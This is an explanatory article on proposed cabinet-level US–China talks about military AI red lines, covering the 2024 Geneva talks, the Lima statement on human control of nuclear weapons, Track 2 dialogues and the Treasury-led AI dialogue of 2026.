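# Cabinet-Level US–China Talks on Military AI Red Lines Between Summits

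## The proposal for cabinet-level talks on military AI, and the terms it uses

In May 2026 Mike Lyons, a West Point graduate, combat veteran and media commentator, proposed that the United States and China hold a cabinet-level session on military AI before the end of the year. Military AI means AI that armed forces use in weapons, targeting, intelligence, planning, cyber operations or command. A cabinet-level session is a formal meeting led by ministers or their equivalents, who rank below heads of government and above working officials. Lyons made the proposal in RealClearWire's *The Summit Trump Should Schedule After Beijing* (2026), which came out as President Donald Trump arrived in Beijing for a summit with China's leader, Xi Jinping. Lyons expected the two men to discuss trade, rare earths, Taiwan and Iran's proxies, and asked only that they agree to a later meeting on "red lines",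 meaning uses of military AI that a state rules out for itself or will not accept from the other side.

The first item would be a commitment that humans keep final authority over the use of nuclear weapons. Xi had said as much to the Biden administration in 2024, but only verbally, according to Lyons, who wanted Trump to get it in writing and make it verifiable. Harder items would follow: common standards for testing autonomous systems, crisis hotlines for AI "glitches", and limits on AI in battle management, the software that tracks forces in a fight and matches weapons to targets.

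Lyons models the proposed talks on the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in which Washington and Moscow agreed to limit long-range nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Neither government trusted the other, but as Lyons tells it, each judged an unlimited race more dangerous than an imperfect agreement. Lyons argues that AI in targeting and command is now nearing the same point. This is a fair reply to the objection that Beijing can't be trusted, which Lyons concedes, but it doesn't explain how anyone would check compliance. SALT limited launchers, such as missile silos and submarine tubes, which satellites could photograph. A promise that a person will decide on nuclear use concerns procedure inside a command post, which satellites can't observe. Lyons asks for the rigour of the old warhead counts but doesn't say what inspectors would count.

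Lyons also wanted Washington to have a clear rule of its own before it asked for transparency from the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that commands China's forces. Congress would require an "AI Finding" for any system that the armed forces build into lethal targeting, similar to the formal "finding" that the president must sign under Title 50 of the US Code before a covert operation goes ahead. The background is a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused contract terms allowing "any lawful use" and kept its restrictions on autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. One federal court issued an injunction. In September 2026 an appeals court sided with the Pentagon by two votes to one, and Anthropic asked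 the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in October. The dispute is therefore still in the courts, as it was when Lyons wrote.

The AI Finding would provide less civilian control than Lyons suggests when he writes of a civilian hand on the "digital trigger". The president would sign a finding for each system when the military adopts the software, perhaps years before anyone uses it to fire a weapon. Lyons also does not say whether an updated model would need a new signature.

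### What leaders can settle and what they hand on

One reason to ask for a second meeting after the leaders have already met is that summits normally depend on long preparation by officials. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Summing Up the Trump Summits* (2018), lower-ranking officials usually spend months or even years narrowing the disagreements, and the leaders then sign what is mostly settled. Trump reversed this order in 2018. His meeting with Kim Jong-un in Singapore produced a vague text, and the one with Vladimir Putin in Helsinki produced none, with no note-taker at the private session. Officials can hardly carry out an agreement if they do not know what their president agreed to. The German Marshall Fund's *China Global Podcast* called the Beijing summit of May 2026 "atypical" and said that preparing for a US–China summit usually takes hundreds of calls and meetings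 between officials.

Historians disagree somewhat about how much leaders achieve by themselves. History News Network's *Do summits succeed?*, a review of a book by David Reynolds, reports his conclusion that "personal" summits between two leaders do not succeed. Oxford University Press' *When to talk and when to walk* (2016) credits the four meetings of Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev between 1985 and 1988 with starting the process that cut nuclear arsenals, but adds that such openings need "constant maintenance through regular communication". The two leaders' foreign ministers did much of that maintenance.

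Only a leader can trade one national interest against another and overrule a ministry that objects. In *The Art of Strategic Engagement*, published in a Chinese state magazine, Josef Gregory Mahoney (2026) argues that only principals have the political capital for such trade-offs. But a president will not spend three days on what counts as human involvement in a targeting system, so leaders give others a mandate to do that work. The Stanley Center's *Chicago Presummit 2012 Policy Memo* (2012) cites the Global Partnership, a programme to keep weapons of mass destruction out of the wrong hands, which G-8 leaders created and officials then ran for years.

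Ministers, the next layer down, can commit their own departments, approve a text within the leaders' mandate, settle disputes that have stopped the experts, and give the experts a deadline. They cannot bind a colleague's department, which matters here because a US treasury secretary commands no troops and China's defence ministry ranks below the Central Military Commission.

Working officials and technical experts rank below cabinet level. They can compare definitions, draft language and explain their procedures to each other, but they cannot accept a limit on their own armed forces. Several specialists would nonetheless start with them. Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wanted working-level experts to spell out what human control of nuclear weapons means in practice. They argued this in CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi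 About Military AI* (2026), ten days before Lyons's article. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* differs more sharply from Lyons. It recommends that government experts meet regularly to discuss how to assess the risks of AI models, without bargaining, and would leave red lines until those exchanges have rebuilt some trust. The Brookings proposal covers AI models in general, so it applies imperfectly to weapons. Still, if ministers meet before their experts have done any work, they will have little to approve except general phrases.

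Talks between officials at any of these levels are called Track 1. Track 2 talks are between scholars, retired officers and other non-officials, who cannot make decisions for their governments and so can try out ideas that a serving official would not risk raising. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security since 2019, and it helped lay the groundwork for the government talks in Geneva in May 2024, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*.

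Lyons asked for one cabinet-level session by a certain date. A standing dialogue, meaning a series of meetings with a fixed format and an expected next date, would be a larger undertaking. Ministers would meet between summits, turn the leaders' general promises into agreed limits, and later check whether both sides had kept them.

### Three kinds of military AI, and what could go wrong

The phrase "military AI" covers systems with very little in common. In decision support, for example, a program sorts through satellite pictures and intercepted signals and gives a commander a list of probable missile launchers, and the commander chooses what to strike. CNAS notes that armed forces have already used AI to plan and target strikes in Ukraine and the Middle East. A human formally makes the decision, but a commander who has ten minutes to review two hundred entries has little control over it.

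An autonomous weapon is different in that nobody approves the particular target. The United Nations describes such weapons as ones that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. A drone would qualify if a person launched it to circle over an area, detect enemy radar and dive on any radar whose signal matched its library.

The third case is AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that warn of an attack, support the decision to use nuclear weapons and carry the orders. Suppose software reads the heat signals from early-warning satellites and reports that missiles are on their way. The president still decides whether to fire back, which satisfies a rule that humans decide on nuclear use. But the president has only minutes to decide and is relying on a software warning that may be wrong. The rule Lyons wants in writing covers the final order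 but would not by itself cover the use of AI in the warning.

These uses create the dangers that lead people to propose talks. One is speed. If each side's defences react automatically to the other's movements, a drone's turn can trigger a radar lock, then jamming, then a shot, before an officer on either side has understood the first step. Lyons calls this "mutually automated destruction" and argues that hesitation kept the Cold War from becoming an open war. Another danger is misreading. A commander who sees an uncrewed vessel swerve towards a destroyer has to guess whether someone ordered it, the software caused it, or a sensor failed, and each case calls for a different response.

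The most concrete worry is that a military AI system could malfunction near the other side's forces. CNAS asks what would happen if one country's autonomous drone ship collided with the other's, or if an AI system launched a cyberattack against the wrong target. Both cases are hypothetical. Talks could help without either side giving up a weapon, because each could learn in advance how the other would tell an accident from an attack, and whom to call.

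### Red lines and the forms a promise can take

A red line can be a limit that a state sets on itself, such as "We will not let AI order a nuclear launch", or a warning to another state, such as "We will treat an AI-run attack on our warning satellites as an act of war". A minister may find a warning easier to state because it doesn't restrict his own forces, but a list made up only of warnings would be an exchange of threats. Both kinds need enough detail for both sides to recognise a breach.

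A promise's form matters as much as its content. In a unilateral declaration, a state announces its own policy and can drop it without another state's agreement. China made one in February 2026, when its delegate at an international conference said that China would not enter an AI arms race with other countries. In a parallel statement, two governments say the same thing separately, each in its own words or its own readout (the summary a government publishes after a meeting), with no joint document. The 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons was a parallel statement.

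A political commitment is a text that states endorse but that does not bind them legally. The United States launched one on military AI in 2023, and CNAS counts 54 other countries that now support it. A treaty binds its parties under international law, and in the United States it needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, so no cabinet secretary can bring one into force at a meeting.

Legal force and verification are separate questions. The Biological Weapons Convention is a treaty but has no inspection system, while two governments could add data exchanges or visits to a purely political text. Lyons's request for something written and verifiable would therefore not need a treaty, though it would need more than a sentence in a readout. The November 2026 understanding has not reached that stage. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*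 (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a television interviewer that the two leaders had agreed on human involvement in major military operations. His spoken account gives ministers very little text to work from.

### Why two countries, when eighty-five had already met

Governments were already discussing military AI in larger groups. The best-known forum is REAIM, the summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023. Its third meeting, held in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, produced a voluntary political declaration, *Pathways to Action* (REAIM, 2026). The declaration lists miscalculation, bias, loss of control and escalation among the risks, says that decision-support systems should support human judgement and not replace it, and invites states to consider crisis-communication arrangements. It would place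 few limits on military commanders. The United States and China both declined to endorse it.

The number of signatories grew after the summit. Victoria Waldersee reported for Reuters in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) that 35 of the 85 countries present signed on 5 February. Three weeks later the total was 40, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore. The undated list in the *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has 45 names, still without the United States or China. Lyons's figure of 35 was therefore correct on the day of the summit but out of date by May. His remark that no signatory has the computing power or data to set off a global catastrophe is also too strong, since Britain and France, which both have nuclear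 weapons, signed on the first day.

Support had been wider before. RSIS counts more than 50 endorsements for the 2023 document and more than 60 for the one in 2024. It records that Washington backed both and Beijing only the first. (Waldersee leaves China out of both, but the RSIS account takes the two documents one by one and is probably the better guide.)

Although China declined to sign, its delegate, Li Chijiang, told the summit that weapon systems must always remain under human control, according to the Chinese readout in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. The same newsletter relays an explanation by Jin Liang, a reporter for *Beijing Daily*, of why neither country joined. In Jin's view, China found phrases such as "responsible use" vague and feared rules that would lock in the lead of countries already ahead, while the United States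 wanted to keep its own lead and its freedom to deploy. Jin's account of American motives deserves some discount because it comes from a Chinese newspaper. Waldersee adds that, according to delegates, strained relations between Washington and its European allies had made some countries reluctant to sign anything jointly.

The formal treaty route is no quicker. In November 2026 the 128 parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus, failed to open negotiations on a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The United States and Russia were among those opposed, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The parties gave an expert group two more years to draft a text and postponed deciding whether it will be binding. Washington and Beijing also disagree about how far the UN should set the rules, according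 to *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), which lists official two-country talks on military AI as an option. That disagreement was still evident in November, when Trump rejected global regulation of AI and Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

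Talks between two governments avoid the dispute over the UN, and no third state can block them. There is also some evidence that the United States and China will accept bilaterally what they will not support in larger forums. RSIS notes that every nuclear-armed state voted against or abstained on a 2025 General Assembly resolution about AI and nuclear weapons. The A Coruña text left out both a binding rule on human control of nuclear decisions and a permanent dialogue mechanism, which an expert commission had recommended. Yet Xi and Biden had already affirmed human control of nuclear use bilaterally in 2024. That is only one example, and neither side gave up anything it was known to want, but it is the reason Lyons's first request looks achievable.

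A smaller meeting of ministers would still face two obstacles that, by Jin's account in Geopolitechs, Washington and Beijing share. Military AI is so secret that nobody can easily verify a rule about it, and the technology changes faster than diplomats can write. Some American analysts also doubt that China would come to bargain. Chris McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, predicted that Beijing would not negotiate on AI safety in good faith at the May summit, and recommended a narrow dialogue together with maximum pressure through export controls on chips. His advice would still allow a meeting, though with a much shorter agenda than Lyons had in mind.

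## The first US–China government talks on AI, 2023–2024

Before Trump went to Beijing in 2026, the United States and China had tried a narrow government dialogue on AI that lasted for one meeting, in Geneva in May 2024. Six months later, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement probably came more through a private channel between Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Wang Yi, China's senior diplomat, than through the officials who had met in Geneva.

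### Woodside, November 2023

Washington wanted the nuclear pledge well before it secured one. In June 2023, Sullivan suggested that nuclear powers could require "a human in the loop" for the command and use of their weapons, according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. Shortly before Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, the *South China Morning Post* reported that they were about to pledge a ban on AI in autonomous weapons and in the control of nuclear warheads. They made no such pledge. They also did not set up formal discussions on the nuclear question, but Biden's aides said Sullivan would keep talking to Wang about it, according to Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*.

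Lawfare suggested several possible reasons why China held back, which could also apply to any later American proposal. The two governments had hardly ever talked directly about military AI. The United States had already adopted the rule for itself in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, so Beijing would have gained nothing new by agreeing to it. "Reactive devaluation", the tendency to think less of an offer because an adversary made it, may also have played a part. Other states were cautious too. In 2023 Washington removed a similar clause from its own political declaration on military AI to avoid putting off other signatories.

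The two leaders did agree to hold talks on AI in general, though the American and Chinese accounts differed. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) said the talks would address the risks of advanced AI and improve its safety. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023) reported only that there would be talks. Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* noted this difference and warned that the two sides could use the talks to air grievances. It recommended excluding American export controls on chips and Chinese surveillance, and suggested that an agreement to let only humans make nuclear launch decisions could be an early success.

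### Geneva, May 2024

The officials met on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, the National Security Council's senior director for technology, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American team. It also included people from the Commerce Department. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese team, according to Geopolitechs' translation of the Chinese readout. Yang brought officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Neither government listed anyone from its defence ministry or armed forces.

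The delegations were not senior. Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss 'AI Risk'* (2024) called the Americans "mid-tier" and noted that Center did not have the rank of ambassador. Before the talks, American officials told reporters to expect no joint statement, technical collaboration or bargaining over technology controls.

Each government then published its own account. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) called the discussion "candid and constructive" and said the Americans had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". The Chinese found it "in-depth, professional and constructive", according to CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024). They asked for the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI and objected to American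 "restrictions and repression". The two sides agreed that AI brings opportunities and risks, but neither gave a date for another meeting. Each had raised roughly the grievance that the Brookings roadmap predicted, if by "misuse" the Americans partly meant surveillance, which they did not specify.

Observers have since called the Geneva talks a mismatch, but they disagree about what was mismatched. Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander argue in a July 2026 Brookings article that the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, so the conversation drifted into politics and trade. The delegation lists only partly support this. Chhabra and Center held policy jobs, and China's team included officials from the ministries that deal with science and industry. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* criticizes both sides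 because generalists ran the meeting and neither country had an institution with both the skill to test advanced models and the authority to act on the results. Neither side put its arms control specialists in charge, although China's foreign ministry has a department of them.

A third explanation fits the lists better. Yang's job was to manage relations with the United States, while Chhabra and Center dealt with technology and security. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* infers that Beijing wanted the talks mainly to steady the wider relationship, as it had with climate talks, while Washington wanted a specialised discussion of risks. If so, the two teams had different aims, and sending more engineers would not have changed them.

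It is also unclear how much of the agenda was military. In both the Brookings article and Tech Policy Press, MacCarthy and Schonander say that the Geneva talks focused on military applications, but reports from the time give weaker support for this. Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) listed China's announced agenda as technological risks, global governance and "other issues of respective concern". Reports of the same American press briefing also differed. Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024) said that delegates would discuss AI's roles in military and national security matters. Breaking Defense reported that the officials would not say whether nuclear command would come up and placed the talks alongside civilian work on AI safety. On the eve of the meeting, Table.Media's *AI dialogue* (2024) reported that Washington was urging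 China to join a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons.

Neither government mentioned military AI in its readout. The subject may well have come up, but it is unlikely to have been the focus, because neither side listed any defence officials.

### The channel between Sullivan and Wang

Biden and Xi had agreed to create this channel in Bali in November 2022, to put a "floor" under relations. A Chinese spy balloon over the United States delayed it by some months. Sevastopulo (2024) reconstructed its history from interviews with officials on both sides in *The inside story of the secret backchannel between the US and China*, published in the *Financial Times*. Sullivan and Wang first met in Vienna in May 2023, for more than eight hours over two days. They limited the dinner to four officials a side so that the two men would talk instead of reading out prepared points. In Malta that September,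 they planned the Woodside summit and discussed creating an AI dialogue. They settled the last details of the summit in Washington in October, and met again in Bangkok in January 2024 and in Beijing on 27 and 28 August.

The channel between Sullivan and Wang led to the Geneva meeting. The idea came up in Malta, the leaders approved it at Woodside, and Sullivan and Wang discussed the next steps in Bangkok. At that point the American side expected the talks in the spring, according to the White House's *Background Press Call on APNSA Jake Sullivan's Meeting* (2024). In Beijing, Sullivan and Wang agreed to a second round "at an appropriate time", according to the Chinese readout reproduced in Pekingnology's *Readouts of Wang Yi*.

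Most likely, Sullivan and Wang handled the nuclear statement all the way from Woodside to Lima, and the Geneva officials had little to do with it. Biden's aides had left the subject to the two men after Woodside. Sullivan later wrote that the statement took more than a year to negotiate, so the work began well before Geneva. *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026) doesn't say where the two sides settled the wording. Sevastopulo, writing just before the Beijing meeting, mentions the AI dialogue but not the nuclear pledge. When a reporter in Lima asked whether China's position had moved, Sullivan replied, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today." Sullivan judged that Geneva had no significant results, although the two sides did identify areas of risk that needed more work.

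This arrangement was close to the cabinet-level contact that Lyons would propose in 2026. Wang was foreign minister and a member of the Politburo, while Sullivan spoke for the president but ran no department. Neither was in charge of armed forces. Officials from both countries told Sevastopulo that the arrangement worked partly because of the two men's personalities, and that the Chinese preferred dealing with Sullivan even though they thought he was tough.

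### The Lima statement, 16 November 2024

Biden and Xi met in Lima eleven days after Trump won the American election. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they agreed that humans must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. They also called for weighing the risks of military AI and developing it "in a prudent and responsible manner".

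The Chinese foreign ministry published two accounts on the same day. The first, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), included the nuclear sentence but not the one on military AI. A few hours later, a ministry spokesperson published a longer overview with both. The Lowy Institute's *Reading between the lines* suggests that the placement of the nuclear sentence at the very end of the first account's main text may reflect Beijing's reluctance. That is possible, though the ministry did publish both sentences that day. Both governments put the commitment in writing, although separately and without signing a joint document, so Lyons's complaint that Xi had given his word only verbally is not quite right.

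The nuclear sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It doesn't mention AI and is linked to it only by appearing in a paragraph about AI. Under this sentence, as under the rule Lyons wanted in writing, AI could still supply the warning, recommend a response or transmit the order. The sentence doesn't cover conventional strikes, even a strike by an autonomous weapon on a radar that the other side relies on for nuclear warning. The two governments also didn't define human control. The sentence on military AI is broader but doesn't prohibit any specific use.

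The 2022 US policy for its own forces goes further. It keeps a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use, as quoted by Lawfare. "Informing" seems to include warning and advice. The REAIM declaration that China declined to sign in Seoul in September 2024 also called for human control and involvement in "all actions" concerning nuclear weapons, AFP reported in Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024).

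Beijing rejected the broad wording in September and accepted narrow wording in November, so it may not have changed its mind. Other explanations are possible, such as a preference for dealing with Washington directly. Sullivan declined to speak for the Chinese when reporters asked him about Seoul.

MacCarthy and Schonander argue that each government already thought it wise to keep humans in control, and that neither made its restraint depend on the other's. In their view, the two sides negotiated only the timing and context of the Lima announcement, so it was not a bargain. Considerable evidence supports this view. American policy dated from 2022, and no American concession in return is publicly known. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), Sullivan said he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to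 AI.

The argument is weaker for China. At the time of the Geneva talks, Paul Scharre of CNAS pointed out that China's military had not publicly made the pledge that the United States had, whatever it did in practice, according to *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva* (Keaten, 2024). Scharre also called the pledge "a low bar to clear", yet agreement took more than a year. Sullivan says this was because Chinese officials are sceptical of American proposals for reducing risk, and because Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so a statement with Washington would separate Beijing from Moscow. Sullivan has an interest in making the result look hard-won, but China's refusals at Woodside and Seoul suggest that the resistance was real.

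The two governments seem to have negotiated over whether and how China would say this publicly but not, as far as anyone has shown, over what either would do with its forces. MacCarthy and Schonander are therefore right that nobody traded limits, but getting a public commitment from Beijing took more than choosing a date. A minister could cite Lima as a precedent for securing such a commitment, but not for the kind of exchange of limits Lyons had in mind when he invoked SALT.

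### The Brookings–Tsinghua talks

A group of American and Chinese non-officials held eleven meetings on AI in the years when officials held one. Several members described the talks at a public event, and Brookings published the transcript as *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). The idea came up at a forum that Tsinghua University hosted in July 2019, and the first round followed in October. By January 2025 the group had met in third countries and, during the pandemic, by video, with funding from the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian charity. It published nothing for the first few years. Chris Meserole, who helped start the talks at Brookings, thinks this privacy helped build trust.

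Early on, the teams exchanged memos about how AI systems fail. Meserole considers these among the most useful things they did. If each side thinks the other doesn't understand how unreliable AI is, each will expect its rival to rush weapons into service and will be tempted to skip its own safety checks. Reading the other side's description of the same failures gives each less reason to do so.

They later turned to scenarios and war games. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who designed many of them, wrote scenarios about accidents that either country could have caused, so that nobody would spend the session defending their own side. When the group met in person, Americans and Chinese played on the same team and worked through how an AI mistake in a conventional war might escalate. Even the first attempt included a nuclear scenario, which the participants found they could discuss.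 The two sides also took turns writing the scenarios, which showed each what the other feared most.

A working group also compiled a glossary of AI terms, which the two institutions published in August 2024. It was modeled on the list of nuclear terms that the five permanent members of the Security Council finished in 2022 after ten years of work. Dong Ting of Tsinghua said the aim was mainly to find out why the two countries understood phrases such as "meaningful human control" differently, rather than to agree on one definition. Understanding those differences is useful preparation for officials who have to negotiate the phrases later.

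It is unclear how much of this reached the two governments. Colin Kahl, who led the American team and had been under secretary of defense for policy under Biden, said the participants had found they agreed on human control of nuclear launches, and was proud that the presidents then endorsed the principle. Andrew Forrest, Minderoo's founder, went further and traced the Lima agreement to the glossary. That is doubtful, because the glossary came out three months before Lima, when the official negotiation was well under way, and Washington had held the principle since 2022. More plausibly, the talks let Chinese experts examine the idea in private before their government had to answer.

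Schneider said the United States had published its policies on military AI while the group was still waiting for Chinese equivalents. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua said political tension had held back progress in the talks.

### Why no second round followed

Wang and Sullivan agreed in August 2024 to hold another round of official talks, but it never took place. One explanation is that Washington, according to Geopolitechs, was lukewarm about a safety dialogue after Trump returned to office, and the two governments focused on chip exports and computing power. The Asia Society analysis gives more weight to how the Biden administration had set up the channel. Diplomats and National Security Council staff ran it, no agency with technical capacity and authority over advanced models was responsible for it, and both the channel and Center's post disappeared in the transition. MacCarthy and Schonander blame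 the mismatch between the delegations, which in their view had already stalled the Geneva meeting.

The people who had agreed to a second round stayed in office for nearly five months after the Beijing meeting, so the change of president can't explain why the round didn't take place in that time. China may have preferred to wait for the election, and the Geneva talks had left no draft or unfinished task that would have forced the two sides to set a date. Taiwan may also have been a cause. In July 2024 Beijing broke off separate talks on reducing nuclear risks, citing American arms sales to the island, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*. But it agreed to a second round of AI talks the following month, so it evidently treated the two sets of talks differently.

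The Asia Society argument is partly persuasive for the period after January 2025. A permanent office with its own experts might have kept some contact going, but an administration with no interest in the talks could have told that office to stop. Before Trump took office, Sullivan was asked in Lima whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry out even what the two leaders had agreed that day. He answered, "No, obviously not." The two governments did not agree to restart the talks until May 2026, this time with the US Treasury in the lead.

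## The Treasury-led US–China AI talks of 2026

When Washington and Beijing resumed government talks on AI in 2026, much more senior officials led them than in Geneva. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led for the United States, and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who handles economic policy and trade, led for China. By the end of September the two governments had agreed to set up an incident channel for warning each other about a serious AI-related event. Bessent and He had the rank that Lyons wanted for a cabinet-level session, but they discussed AI as part of their trade talks, and there is no known session on military AI. The closest the two countries came to a military red line was an understanding that, according to Bessent, Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen on 19 November, though no known Chinese statement confirms it.

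### Beijing in May

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. A White House fact sheet dated 17 May, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), presented the results mainly as good news for businesses and consumers. It also said the two countries would build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". In arms control, strategic stability means that neither side has a reason to strike first. But this phrase came from Beijing and, as the Arms Control Association points out, referred to politics and economics as much as to the military balance. It gave officials no particular mandate to discuss weapons.

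On 19 May China confirmed that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI. Early opinions varied. The Fudan University analysis, dated 25 May, credited the summit with helping to bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework". DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists published at Stanford University, called the promise of the newly announced channels uncertain.

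Reuters first reported the planned talks on July 21, according to Asia Times (2026). Asia Times expected the leaders' top AI subjects in September to be the risks of the most advanced models and the protection of intellectual property, both mainly civilian matters.

*Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, called the May summit the likely first of four meetings between the two presidents that year, an unusually full calendar. The first gap between meetings lasted about nineteen weeks, the second eight, and the third will last about four. Officials therefore had frequent deadlines but, after September, little time to draft anything difficult. CSIS also thought that Beijing wanted to prolong the trade truce and prevent new tariffs and export controls, which gave it a reason to keep almost any kind of talks going.

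### Why Washington returned to the subject

After Trump returned to office in 2025, his administration at first showed little interest in discussing AI safety with China. One likely reason it changed course is Mythos, an Anthropic model whose skill at finding and exploiting software weaknesses alarmed officials in the spring of 2026. Such a model could help an attacker break into a bank or a power grid, and American officials had to assume that China would eventually have one too.

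Washington's later proposal fits this explanation. Before the September summit, the US proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). By November, Bessent was calling Chinese models "dangerous" and linking them to cyberattacks, AsiaOne reports. Still, the role of Mythos is partly inferred from timing, and Bessent publicly gave a broader purpose, which was to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. The Treasury probably took the lead because Bessent was already running the trade talks with He, though concern about banks might also have been a reason.

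According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators said the Trump administration wanted to talk because it feared China was pulling ahead, particularly after Beijing formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July. China had confirmed the dialogue two months before the conference, which counts against this as the original cause, though the partnerships may have made the subject more urgent by September. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) makes the milder point that the agreement acknowledges China as a serious competitor.

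The US government was now willing to talk, but its position on accepting limits had changed much less. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, supported dialogue but warned that it must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. His objection was to worldwide rules, so it would not necessarily apply to a bilateral promise about weapons. Trump's reluctance is a greater obstacle to such a promise, because a red line is a kind of guardrail.

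### New York and Washington in September

Bessent and He met in New York on the weekend of 19 and 20 September, days before Xi arrived for a state visit. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the AI discussion as part of "consultations on economic and trade issues" and called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive. China had used much the same adjectives about Geneva, so they reveal little. Berkowitz adds that Bessent concentrated on creating the incident channel.

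Xi and Trump held talks at the White House on 24 September. *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (Li and Yan, 2026), a Chinese-language Xinhua report, includes a few lines on AI from each man. Xi wanted the two countries to play to their strengths instead of guarding against each other, probably a complaint about American chip controls. He also said that they could continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent misuse of the technology, and that humans must keep control of it. According to the report, Trump replied that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking and cooperate more. The report does not mention either man discussing weapons.

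The White House released its list of results late on Friday 25 September, in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) followed on Saturday. On AI the two accounts are close:

| Subject | White House, as reported by Stan | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence" (SI), a term both leaders accepted | "Artificial intelligence" |
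| Purpose of the dialogue | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next round | By November 2026 | In November |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A communication channel for AI-related incidents |

The Americans called the new body the US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue, or SI Dialogue, while Xinhua called it a dialogue on AI. The difference is harmless for now, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, but it could cause trouble when officials define an incident. Most researchers use "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than any human. An official who understood the name in that sense might not think it worth reporting that a faulty program had mistaken a fishing boat for a warship.

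Both governments also described the November meeting as the next one, which suggests that they counted the New York talks as the first. Xi's remark about continuing the dialogue suggests the same. China continued to support dialogue with the United States publicly, and on 28 September called it an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

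Neither government defined which incidents the channel would cover. Berkowitz noted that it was also unclear what kinds of notification each side would give. The White House agreed to a channel for incidents in general, which could include an accident with a military system, but there is no published statement that it does.

Military communications were a separate item. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), China's foreign ministry announced that the two sides would sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces. Nobody appears to have linked this memorandum to the AI channel, although a collision involving an autonomous vessel could fall under both.

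### AI inside the trade talks

Bessent and He discuss AI within the trade consultations, so trade deadlines keep them meeting even when neither has anything new to offer on AI. The Geneva officials had no similar reason to keep meeting. In September the leaders extended their trade truce by only two months, ABC News reports, and the two governments were still working on tariff cuts for roughly $30 billion of goods through a new Board of Trade.

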